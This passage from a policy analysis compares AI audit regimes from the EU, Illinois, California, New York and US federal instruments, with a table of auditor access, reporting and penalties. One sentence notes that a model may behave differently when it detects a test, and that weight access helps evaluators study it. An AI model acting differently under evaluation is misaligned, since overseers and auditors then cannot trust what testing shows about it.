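MLex (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported both California laws while pressing Congress for baseline federal audit standards. Their argument for a single set of rules is reasonable because an auditor who handles model weights should meet the same security standard in every state. The companies also have an interest in how demanding that standard is.

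Companies pledged in the White House Accord of 29 September 2026 to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but the accord is voluntary. If a signatory turned an auditor away, the auditor could publicize the broken promise but could not use the accord to obtain its records.

### The instruments compared

The table shows the position in December 2026, except for the FRONTIER Act, whose last recorded status is from September.

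| Instrument and status | Who examines | What they may see | What they report | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 37; in force, for large platforms | A firm that the platform hires | All relevant data and premises; answers to questions | An opinion; public report, with the full text for regulators | Fine of up to 6% of turnover |
| AI Act, Article 92; in force | The AI Office or experts the Commission appoints | Whatever suits the evaluation, up to weights, source code and employee-level access | Findings to the Commission; no duty to publish | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
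| EU Code of Practice; in use, voluntary | Evaluators the developer selects | "Appropriate" access | Test results that support the developer's risk assessment | The AI Office can enforce the underlying duties |
| Illinois SB 315; enacted, audits from 2028 | An auditor the developer hires | Materials "reasonably necessary" | Compliance, deviations and internal controls; redacted public report | Penalty of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
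| California SB 813 and AB 1405; enacted, criteria due by 2028 and registry by 2029 | Designated or registered auditors | Whatever the contract allows | A signed report to the client; designated organizations also report their methods to the state | Nothing; no duty to hire an auditor |
| New York RAISE Act; enacted, effective 2027 | No required auditor | Published protocols | No audit report | No audit to refuse |
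| FRONTIER Act; bill in committee | Independent auditors | Records, staff and systems in the June draft | Compliance with safety plans in the June draft | No legal effect unless enacted |
| White House Accord; voluntary | An external auditor or evaluator | Whatever the company agrees to | Whatever the company agrees to | No legal penalty |

### What a legal duty changes

When audits are mandatory, access no longer depends on a developer's willingness to admit an auditor, but the developer may still be able to replace an auditor it dislikes. An Illinois developer will have to hire an auditor every year, but it can replace a critical one with a more lenient firm. Even though the law bans paying for a favourable result, an auditor can still hope that leniency will get it hired again. Article 92 deals with this better because the Commission appoints the experts, although its evaluations have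 no fixed schedule.

Legal duties also make lying riskier for a developer, but they do not give the auditor a way to recognize a lie or find a missing record. A right to all relevant data would have let the Hugging Face investigators insist on a fuller search for transcripts, but they would still have needed their comparison with the message board to learn that they needed one.

Anyone relying on an audit must also assume that the auditor is skilled. Illinois requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI has no agreed technical standards. Fines also can't prevent a model from behaving differently when it detects a test. Access to the weights gives evaluators more ways to study such a model, which is one reason the Commission's power could matter even if rarely used.

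In one respect, Anthropic's voluntary agreement with METR protects readers more than the Illinois law does, because METR can publicly object when it thinks a redaction goes too far. Under the Illinois law, the developer decides what to redact, writes the justification, and can impose confidentiality requirements on the auditor. The auditor has no express right to tell readers that the missing passages matter.
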